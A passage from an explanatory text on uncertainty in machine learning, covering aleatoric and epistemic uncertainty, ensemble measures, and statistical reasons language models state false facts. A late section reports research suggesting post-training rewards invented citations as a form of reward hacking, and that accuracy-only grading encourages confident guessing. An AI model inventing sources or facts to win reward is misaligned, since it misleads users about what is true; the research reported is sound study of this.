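| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/3 |

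The tosses of the unknown coin tend to match because the first toss is evidence about the bias. After one head, the chance of another is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, while for the fair coin it is still 1/2.

*It's all in your head* (2026) credits Bruno de Finetti with the theorem that connects chance to degrees of belief. Suppose someone's probability for any series of tosses, however long, depends only on the number of heads and not on their order. The theorem shows that this person forecasts exactly like someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias and has a definite distribution over that bias. The whole distribution can be recovered from the person's forecasts for long series, but a forecast for one toss gives only its mean.

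The same limit applies to training data. Suppose one bag holds fair coins and a mixed bag holds coins whose probabilities of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model is told only which bag each coin came from. If the data contain one toss per coin, each bag produces a random sequence with heads half the time. The two sequences have the same distribution, so no loss and no amount of data can help the model tell the bags apart. Two tosses per coin would show a difference, because they agree half the time for the fair bag and two thirds of the time for the mixed one.

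Bengs and colleagues point out that ordinary datasets usually contain at most one outcome for any exact input, so a model can estimate probabilities only by assuming that similar inputs behave alike.

### Training on pairs of answers

Forecasting two tosses of a coin separately, at 50% each, gives a cross-entropy of 1.386 nats per pair for either bag. The best joint forecast for the mixed bag gives 1.330 nats. A model trained on pairs from the mixed bag can therefore lower its loss by 0.057 nats by learning that tosses of the same coin tend to agree.

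Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build a method on this in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, and then predicts the second with the first in view, which they call cheating. A model that already knew the true probabilities would gain nothing from the peek. The amount of cheating for heads is

P(first is heads) × [P(second is heads, given that the first was) − P(first is heads)].

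The formula gives zero for the fair bag and ½ × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12 for the mixed one, which is the variance of biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. In general, if the model's forecasts for pairs are calibrated, the formula gives the variance of the true probability among inputs that the model treats alike.

Pairs of outcomes can therefore be used to measure the grouping loss described earlier without the true probabilities, which nobody knows. In that example, the true chances for the two inputs were 90% and 10%, so two independent outcomes for the same input would both be "yes" in (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of cases. If both inputs had a 50% chance, as forecast, the rate would be 25%. The difference, 0.16, is the grouping loss under squared error.

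The variance also limits how often the model can be far off. If the variance is 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01, and by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1% of such inputs have a true probability more than 0.1 away from the forecast. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous pictures, synthetic language tasks and navigation with incomplete information, and it gave better estimates of the models' ignorance than existing techniques did.

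Ignorance in this sense includes lacking the computing power to find an answer. A model that can't calculate the 5,000th digit of π may treat it like the roll of a ten-sided die. But two people who looked up the digit separately would always agree, while two rolls of the die would match only one time in ten.

The two answers to each question must be independent. If one annotator copies the other, the two will agree even when the answer is a matter of chance, and the fair coins will look like coins of unknown bias. Text from the web would be a poor source of pairs because pages often contain text copied from other pages.

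### More than two labels

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to any number of labels in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their models predict a distribution over possible probabilities, called a second-order distribution. Such a model is higher-order calibrated if, across all the inputs that receive the same prediction, the true probabilities follow the predicted distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs, with no assumptions about the data.

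How many labels per input this takes depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the irreducible part for a coin is p(1 − p), and its average is half the share of pairs that disagree, so two labels are enough. Under cross-entropy, they are not. The table shows three bags of coins that all produce two heads a third of the time and two tails a third of the time:

| Coins in the bag | Average irreducible cross-entropy |
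|---|---|
| Biases spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.500 |
| Half land heads 21% of the time, half 79% | 0.516 |
| One sixth always heads, one sixth always tails, the rest fair | 0.462 |

Two tosses per coin cannot distinguish these bags, no matter how many coins are tossed. Three or four tosses per coin narrow the possibilities, and many tosses per coin reveal the distribution of biases, but collecting that many labels is expensive.

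### Joint forecasts for different inputs

The same unknown can also affect two different inputs. Suppose a classifier gives each of two bird photographs a 50% chance of showing species X and a 50% chance of showing species Y. If the photographs clearly show the same kind of bird and the classifier just doesn't know its name, the two labels should be the same. If the photographs are too blurred to tell, the labels may well differ. The best joint forecast for the two labels is therefore different in these two cases, even though the forecast for each photograph is the same.

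Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested such joint forecasts in *The Neural Testbed*. They generated many random problems from a known process, so what remained unknown after training varied between problems. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single labels well but made poor joint forecasts. The quality of the joint forecasts determined how well the methods did in decision tasks.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), from the same group, adds a small network, called an epinet, to an ordinary one. The epinet takes one or more random numbers as input, and different draws give different predictions, as different members of an ensemble do. Networks with an epinet made better joint forecasts than ensembles with hundreds of members, using a small fraction of the computation. But the training still uses ordinary labels, and the variation between draws comes partly from a fixed random component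 that the designers build in. The joint score therefore tests a representation of ignorance that was not learned from the labels alone.

Once a language model is trained, a developer can imitate the second toss by adding one answer to the prompt and asking the question again. *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. If the question is "Name a city in Britain", adding that somebody else said "London" should make little difference to a model that has learned several cities. If the question asks for an obscure date that the model hasn't learned, a suggested date may change its answer a lot. This helps to detect hallucinations on questions with several right answers, where a low probability for each answer isn't a sign of error. But the second answer comes from the model rather than the world, so the method, like semantic entropy,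 can miss an error that the model makes consistently.

### Asking for an honest second-order distribution

Extra labels would be unnecessary if a network could learn from one label per input to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over the possible probabilities of an outcome. Several research groups have trained networks to do this. With conclusive evidence that a coin is fair, the network should put all the weight on a 50% chance of heads, and with no evidence about the coin, it should spread the weight over the whole range from 0 to 100%.

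One common design averages an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy, over the reported distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that this encourages false certainty. If a report spreads probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin, the average of −ln p is 1 nat on any toss, but if it puts all the probability on 50%, the average is only 0.693. The same holds for any convex loss, because the loss of the average forecast is never higher than the average loss of the individual forecasts. The best report is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 70%, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or 7,000 in 10,000.

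The usual remedy is to add a penalty, λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from an even distribution, which raises the loss for concentrated reports. If the penalty applies to every example, more data doesn't weaken it relative to the rest of the loss. With cross-entropy and λ = 1, the best report for a fair coin has a standard deviation of 0.25 regardless of the number of tosses, close to the 0.29 of an even distribution. A model that has learned the coin is fair would therefore still report almost complete ignorance.

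If the penalty instead counts once for the whole sample, cross-entropy with λ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating from an even prior. The spread of belief then shrinks as data accumulate, as it should, but λ sets how fast. The simulations by Bengs and colleagues appear to use this version, with squared loss and 1,000 possible values for the bias. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the belief was about as concentrated as an even spread over 11 values with λ = 0.1, and over 92 values with λ = 10. With λ = 0.00001, all the belief was on one value after only ten tosses. The evidence was comparable in each case, so the reported ignorance depended mainly on the developer's choice of λ.

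In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether some other loss could do better. The core of the difficulty fits in a few lines. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the distribution R when the outcome is y, and let m be the average chance of heads under the model's actual belief. The expected loss is

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails).

This formula depends on the belief only through its mean, m. Someone who knows that the coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it both have m = 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both. The same reports are therefore best for both, and no loss can make an honest report of their belief the only best report for each person.

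Bengs and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that for losses meeting either of two conditions, an honest report is sometimes worse than a dishonest one. They acknowledge that these conditions don't cover every case. The theorem seems too strong as stated, because squared loss applied to the mean of the report meets their first condition, and an honest report always minimises that loss. The practical conclusion still holds, because any other report with the same mean also minimises it, so the loss gives no incentive to report the spread correctly.

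The argument assumes that the loss compares each report with a single outcome. With two outcomes for the same input, the expected loss also depends on the average of p², which is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one. A proper loss on pairs can therefore penalise someone who claims to know that the unknown coin is fair. Under cross-entropy, the penalty is the 0.057 nats calculated above. But a loss on pairs can penalise a false report only if it gets the mean or variance of p wrong, as the three bags of coins illustrate.

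Bengs and colleagues also object that the true probability for an input is a single fixed number, so there is no true second-order distribution to learn. They conclude that a model can represent its ignorance only by starting from a prior. This is right about one coin considered alone, but the methods based on pairs learn how the true probabilities vary among inputs that the model can't tell apart. For the mixed bag, that distribution is a fact about the coins. It is also a reasonable belief about the next coin from the same bag, but not about a coin from somewhere else.

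### Measuring disagreement in an ensemble

The most common substitute for extra labels is an ensemble of models, each trained in the usual way. If all the models predict a 50% chance of rain, the method attributes the uncertainty to chance. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the method attributes much of the uncertainty to ignorance.

Hofman and colleagues measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with a proper loss. They assume that one ensemble member is right but nobody knows which. The total uncertainty is the expected loss of the average forecast. The aleatoric part is the expected loss that would remain if we learned which member was right and used its forecast. The epistemic part is the difference, which is how much we expect learning this to reduce the loss.

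The table applies this to two ensembles of two members each. The Brier score here is the sum over both outcomes.

| Members' chance of rain | Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | Log-loss | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 53% |
| | Brier | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 64% |
| | Zero-one | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 80% |
| 90% and 60% | Log-loss | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 | 11% |
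| | Brier | 0.375 | 0.330 | 0.045 | 12% |
| | Zero-one | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0% |

In the first ensemble, between about half and four fifths of the uncertainty is ignorance, depending on the loss. In the second, under the zero-one loss, none of it is, because both members would predict "rain" and finding out which one is right would not change the prediction. But the difference between 60% and 90% would matter a great deal to someone setting an insurance premium.

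Even with the loss fixed, there is more than one way to do the calculation. The excess loss compares a true distribution with a forecast, and an ensemble has to supply a stand-in for both. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, work out the alternatives. For the members at 90% and 10%, the results under log-loss are:

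| Stand-in for the truth | Forecast | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Each member in turn | Average | 0.368 |
| Average | Each member in turn | 0.511 |
| Each member in turn | Each member in turn | 0.879 |
| Average | Average | 0 |

The top row is mutual information, the measure Hofman and colleagues use. The 0.879 is the sum of the two values above it. Researchers have used each of the three as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

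A more serious problem is that all the members can agree and be wrong. Suppose every member is too simple to distinguish the two earlier inputs, with true chances of 90% and 10%, and predicts 50% for both. Because the members agree, under squared loss the ensemble's estimate is 0.25 for aleatoric uncertainty and zero for epistemic uncertainty. Pairs of labels would have revealed the correct figures, which are 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out more generally that errors shared by all the models inflate the aleatoric estimate and shrink the epistemic one, and argue that existing methods capture only part of the variation between models.

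Alamri and colleagues divide disagreement between models into a part that comes from which examples were in the training data and a part that comes from random choices during training, such as the starting parameters. Many ensembles, including the one that Hofman and colleagues use for images, consist of copies of the same network trained on the same data from different starting parameters. Disagreement within these ensembles directly shows only the part that comes from random choices during training.

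### Which loss suits which task

Nobody can observe a model's true uncertainty, so researchers judge measures of it by how useful they are. Hofman and colleagues compare these measures on three tasks and find that no single loss is best for all three.

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer the cases it is most uncertain about. To minimize the loss on the rest, it should decline the cases with the highest expected loss. Chance and ignorance both count toward that loss, since a wrong diagnosis matters just as much to a patient whichever one caused it. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the right criterion is total uncertainty, calculated with the same loss used to evaluate the answers.

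The choice of loss matters only when there are more than two possible answers. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out that the three measures of total uncertainty rank cases identically when there are two. With three answers, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have a lower entropy than 60%, 20% and 20% (0.69 nats against 0.95), but a higher chance that the best guess is wrong (50% against 40%).

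Hofman and colleagues tested the idea with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. The table shows the average loss on the cases the model did not decline to predict, averaged over all decline rates. Lower is better.

| Loss used to judge the answers | Ranked by log-loss measure | Ranked by Brier measure | Ranked by zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
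| Log-loss | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |

Matching the losses gave a clear benefit only for zero-one loss. In the other two rows, the matching measure did slightly worse than another, by less than the variation between runs. The theory assumes that the ensemble's beliefs are accurate, and with twenty shallow trees they may not be. The advantage of total uncertainty over its parts was clearer. Under zero-one loss, ranking by the total of the zero-one measure gave 0.204, compared with 0.225 for its aleatoric part and 0.233 for its epistemic part.

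Another task is to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. Here the epistemic part should be the most useful, because the members have had no reason to agree on such inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then mixed in pictures from elsewhere. The AUROC below is the probability that a foreign picture has a higher epistemic uncertainty than a familiar one:

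| Foreign pictures | Log-loss | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The log-loss measure was best every time, usually only just ahead of the Brier measure but sometimes by much more. The figures for house numbers were 0.969, 0.580 and 0.857 for a network trained on ImageNet that produced its variation by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The zero-one measure does poorly on CIFAR-10 because it is zero whenever all the members favour the same answer, however much their confidence differs. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking may depend on which foreign pictures a test includes.

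It is also unclear what the measure means for such inputs. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of giving a picture of a pigeon to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. The calculation assumes that the picture has a true probability of being a "cat", and it is hard to say what that would be.

In active learning, a model chooses which examples a person should label next. Hofman and colleagues started with 100 labelled handwritten digits and repeatedly added the 100 with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The zero-one measure needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy, and it also did best on medical images of tissue and blood cells. It ignores differences in probability between members that favour the same digit, which hurt it with foreign pictures but helps here. If one member gives the digit 7 a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, a label would probably not change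 the answer, so labelling is more useful where the members favour different digits. However, the test counted only right and wrong answers, so it favoured a measure that ignores such differences.

### Is the two-way division worth keeping?

These difficulties have led some researchers to question the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* points out that some published definitions contradict each other. It argues that a strict division is harmful for many practical tasks, and favors asking where an uncertainty comes from and what the estimate is for.

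*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers care about. The spread of the outcomes, the model's own uncertainty, its accuracy and the effect of further data are separate things, but researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several of them. The paper instead defines reducible uncertainty as how much we expect specified new data to reduce uncertainty.

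Mutual information is then only an estimate of what unlimited data would achieve, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives rain a 90% chance when the true chance is 50%. The mutual information is zero, but the excess cross-entropy is 0.511 nats, and enough data might remove all of it. Mutual information can still be useful for choosing which data to collect, according to the paper.

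*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are incompatible. One defines it as mutual information, and the other as whatever more training data would remove. For example, a sealed box contains either a double-headed or a double-tailed coin, with equal probability. The uncertainty about how the coin will land is 0.693 nats. None of this is chance, because the coin in the box always lands the same way, so by the first definition it is all epistemic. But if the training data consist of tosses of other coins, more data won't reduce the uncertainty, so by the second definition it is aleatoric. A single toss of the coin in the box would remove it. The paper therefore proposes a third category, for ignorance that only a different kind of observation can remove.

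Sale and colleagues (2026), as quoted by Alamri and colleagues, defend the division, writing that its alleged failures are "better understood as flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". The examples here give this view some support. The fair coin and the unknown coin differ, and two tosses are enough to show it. When the zero-one measure of ignorance is zero for members at 90% and 60%, the natural conclusion is that the measure is too crude for the purpose. The sealed box is a harder case, but a defender can classify it by defining epistemic uncertainty as lack of knowledge and giving up the claim that more of the same data will always reduce it. Whether the terms are still useful without that claim remains in dispute, since many people want the distinction to help them decide whether to collect more data.

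Li, Qiu and Shi, in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, keep the mathematics but divide the expected loss into four parts, including one for the model's bias. They argue that the usual two parts depend only on the model's outputs, and so mix randomness in the data with the effects of a badly chosen model.

Alamri and colleagues argue that there is no need to debate which measures are correct, because they follow from the choice of a model and a loss. They draw outcomes from the model's own forecasts and calculate the loss that the true probabilities would have on them. For an ensemble, the expected value of this loss is

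grounding + disagreement + average entropy.

The last two terms are the usual epistemic and aleatoric measures, and different losses give the different versions in use. The first term, grounding, is the divergence between the average forecast and the truth. If the members forecast a 90% and a 60% chance of rain and the true chance is 30%, then under log-loss grounding is 0.430, the disagreement between members is 0.063, and the aleatoric term is 0.499. Alamri and colleagues avoid calling the disagreement "epistemic" because the formula doesn't involve learning or new data. In this example, grounding matters most for whether to trust the forecast, but the ensemble can't calculate it without the true chance of rain.

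## Why a model trained on cross-entropy states false facts

A stranger's birthday is a fixed fact that the stranger's family could tell us. But if a language model's training text never mentions it, the model minimizes its expected cross-entropy by treating the date as random, like a lottery draw, and giving each of the 365 dates about the same probability. The expected loss is then ln 365, or 5.9 nats. Putting 90% on one date and spreading the rest evenly would raise the loss to 8.2 nats, because the favoured date would be wrong 364 times out of 365.

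These probabilities fairly summarise what the model has learned. The falsehood appears when the software draws one date at random from them and states it as plainly as it would state Einstein's birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

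Cross-entropy does little to train a model to output "I don't know", because the loss depends on what the writer of the text put next, and the writer of an obituary usually knows the person's birthday. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If 5% of the texts about obscure people say that the birthday is unknown, the model with the lowest loss outputs this 5% of the time and a made-up date the other 95%.

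If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of ten towns, a model trained on cross-entropy to name the town will give each a probability of 10%. An answer sampled from those probabilities names a single town, with no sign that it is a guess, and is wrong nine times out of ten. A model trained on squared loss to forecast rainfall would predict the average, which is light rain in all ten towns, and that forecast looks vague.

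### Writing valid statements and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare generating valid statements with recognising them, and call the second task the is-it-valid problem.

Suppose every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, and the training text contains only valid ones. In the is-it-valid test, half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. We count its verdict as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong verdicts, and err the probability that a statement generated by the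 model is an error. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

For example, suppose the text consists of birthday statements about 1,000 people, all equally common. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 possible errors. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives those statements 80% of its probability. It spreads the other 20% evenly over all dates for the remaining 200 people. Each of the resulting statements has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects the 200 true ones. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The 800 known statements have a total probability of 80% in both the model and the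 text, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 1/364 = 0.197, and the model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.199.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. A false statement above the threshold has probability 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True statements below the threshold contribute b/2 to err_iiv, where b is their share of the training text. The model must give statements below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

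### Why pretraining makes δ small

Some models never make an error, including one that always answers "I don't know". In the birthday example, a model could recite only the 800 birthdays it has learned. Its δ would be 0.2, which cancels the rest of the bound. But its cross-entropy would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to 200 statements that occur in the text. A less extreme model gives statements about those 200 people a total probability of 1% instead of 20%. This cuts the error rate to about 1% but raises the expected cross-entropy by 0.43 nats per statement.

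To see how training responds, multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the statements above the threshold have a total probability of m under the model and t in the training text, the expected cross-entropy changes by

ln(s × m + 1 − m) − t × ln s.

The slope at s = 1 is m − t, and δ is its absolute value. For the milder model, the slope is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, so training would reduce s and move probability back to the unfamiliar people. If the network can make this adjustment, then by the earlier stopping condition, training can settle only when δ is zero. This is a much weaker requirement than full calibration, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

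The argument therefore applies to pretrained models. Later training with other objectives can increase δ, and Kalai and colleagues cite test results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. They also argue that hallucination is avoidable, since a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

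### Facts that appear only once

The is-it-valid bound is useful only if we know how hard the classification is. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, where each question has one correct answer, drawn uniformly at random and independently of the others, so the training text doesn't help with a question whose answer it doesn't contain.

We can use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often such questions will come up. The estimate is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. Each of these examples would have been new to a model trained on all the others.

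Singletons help estimate how often the model will face facts it has never seen. Suppose the training data contains a million birthday statements, 200,000 about people mentioned once and 800,000 about celebrities mentioned many times. A model could memorise all of these birthdays, including the singletons. But the singleton rate is 0.2, so about one in five further statements from the same source would be about someone new, whose birthday the model could only guess.

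The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a neat trick. Since the trained model can't depend on answers it never saw, we can imagine drawing those answers after training has finished. Whatever verdicts the classifier gives, it is then wrong half the time on average for the unseen questions, so 2 × err_iiv is at least roughly the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

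err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The paper also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen and, for the other questions, abstains as often as the text does and otherwise guesses evenly. The table shows both results for birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.2 and δ = 0:

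| Training examples | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for this learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.195 | 0.199 |

The bound is low at a million examples because the proof allows for unlucky samples, so it isn't evidence that models trained on that many examples do better.

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, pretrained models should hallucinate on "at least 20%" of birthday facts. The theorem's lower bound is always slightly below 20%, and so is the error rate of their own learner with unlimited data. More exactly, a calibrated model with a great deal of data should give a false answer about 20% of the time. This figure is a share of answers, assuming questions come up as often as they do in the training text, and not a share of people, most of whom may never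 appear in that text.

More data does not necessarily lower the rate. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the result that did not include questions or abstentions. They point out that in many collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into one that appears only once.

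### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several ways. Paraphrases also make the singleton rate harder to measure, because a program that compares text would count ten differently worded statements of one birthday as ten singletons.

The result also depends on the answers being independent and having many alternatives. With only ten wrong answers per question, the term 2/|E| would be 0.2 and would completely cancel a singleton rate of 0.2. Real facts can also often be partly inferred from other facts. If someone's name and school narrow their birthplace to two equally likely towns, a calibrated guess is right half the time, compared with one time in 365 for a birthday.

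The questions must also come from the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but expect higher error rates without it. That seems right if users ask about obscure people, but the error rate could be lower than the singleton rate if they ask mostly about celebrities.

The assumption that the model's answers are random samples matters because other ways of choosing an answer can change how often it abstains. Suppose again that the text has "I don't know" in place of 5% of obscure birthdays. A calibrated model then gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each date about 0.26%, so software that always chose the most probable complete answer would abstain every time. In practice, software builds an answer one token at a time. If it picks the most probable token at each step and dates start with the month, it will choose "January", at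 about 8%, over "I don't know", at 5%, and state a date.

### Calibration, novelty and breadth

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause. They use Kalai and Vempala's framework, in which true statements are rare and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and prove that any model that gives some probability to unseen statements will very probably hallucinate, calibrated or not. If the model spreads this probability widely, most of it goes to false statements, and if it concentrates the probability on a few statements, those are almost certainly false. For example, if there is at most one true statement for every 365 unseen ones, there is at least a 90% chance that false statements get at least 97% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements.

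A calibrated model hallucinates because calibration forces it to generate statements that aren't in its training text whenever that text is incomplete. Giving up calibration reduces hallucination only if the model then generates fewer such statements, as the model that reproduced 800 birthdays did.

Other theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion without using a loss. Kalai and colleagues cite papers by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and co-authors on a trade-off between validity and breadth, the share of valid outputs a model can produce. Suppose the examples so far are 4, 8 and 12, and the valid numbers are either all the even numbers or only the multiples of four. A program that outputs only multiples of four never makes an error but may miss half the valid numbers. If it outputs every even number instead, it covers all the valid numbers, but half its output may be wrong.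 Cross-entropy favours breadth for the same reason that it penalises the model that recites only 800 birthdays.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out almost any correct new statement. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that this doesn't describe science, where existing knowledge makes some untested ideas much more plausible than others. They add a "frontier" of these more plausible ideas. If a model's new statements on the frontier are true with an average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries there for every hallucination. At γ = 0.5, it makes one discovery per hallucination. Guesses at birthdays, by comparison, would produce one true statement for every 364 false ones.

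### Experiments with singletons

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on data with a controlled singleton rate. The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it, trained on 10,000 film facts, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The error rate was below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows.

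One experiment trained T5-Small, a small language model, on 10,000 invented biographies with a singleton rate of about 28%. To increase miscalibration on purpose, it repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. False statements fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

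However, repeating examples in the last stage increased false statements in two GPT-2 models, while repeating them in the first stage reduced false statements by 8–10%. Miscalibration therefore makes a lower error rate possible but doesn't guarantee it, as expected from a bound that works in only one direction. The experiments support the theory in small models and artificial data, but they don't establish the singleton rate of a web-scale corpus or whether large models come close to the bound. Evidence from ordinary pretraining is less specific. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites a finding that question-answering accuracy declines for people and things that seldom appear in the training text, but many other theories would also predict this.

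Uzunoglu and colleagues tested larger models on a task where new statements can be correct. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted an example as a singleton if its combination of elements appeared only once. Models trained with more singletons more often found the exact formula of a material added to the database after the training data ended. On held-out materials from the same period as the training data, they produced more new formulas of both kinds, correct and false. Repeating the examples three or five times in the second stage of training removed the benefit of extra singletons. Calibration error then rose with the singleton rate, which fits the theory.

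### Errors with other causes

DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Singletons can't explain this error, because counting follows known rules and the training text is full of examples. The model receives the word as a few tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues classify this as a poor-model error, and the is-it-valid bound still covers it, because such a model is also bad at recognising correct counts.

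A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If the two sentences are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", at least half its completions are wrong, no matter how much text it was trained on.

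Some errors contradict the prompt. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a summary stating that a company beat analysts' expectations when the article said it had missed them. They define hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output, and what counts as accurate depends on the task. Missing facts can't explain the error in the summary, because the article was in the prompt. Kalai and Vempala had already acknowledged that they knew of no clear statistical reason for such errors, since a model could in principle check its output against the source.

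According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and co-authors prove the stronger claim that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. They define hallucination as a disagreement between a model and a computable correct answer. The apparent conflict with the database that says "I don't know" is mostly about definitions, because if only the correct answer counts as agreement, "I don't know" is a failure too.

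Invented references are the hardest errors to explain with the singleton theory, which attributes false statements to facts that appear only once in the training text. Authors, publishers and indexes all list a publication, so its title usually appears many times. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there was no statistical need for models to invent references, yet models are notorious for it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

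Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points to later training as another possible cause. Naboulsi asked twelve versions of open language models, taken from different stages of training, 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models with only pretraining and 56.7% for those with post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the others. Part of the difference between the groups may arise because a model with only pretraining often continues a text without citing anything.

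Naboulsi says the study complements work by Kalai and colleagues, who also blame evaluations that give no credit for admitting ignorance. One explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, whether or not the sources exist. But the models may just be following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi notes that telling these explanations apart would require changing the reward during training.

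## Right-or-wrong grading, and credit for saying "I don't know"

Post-training replaces cross-entropy with a reward. For questions with checkable answers, developers commonly give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model samples several answers to each question, a program grades them, and training raises the probability of answers with higher rewards.

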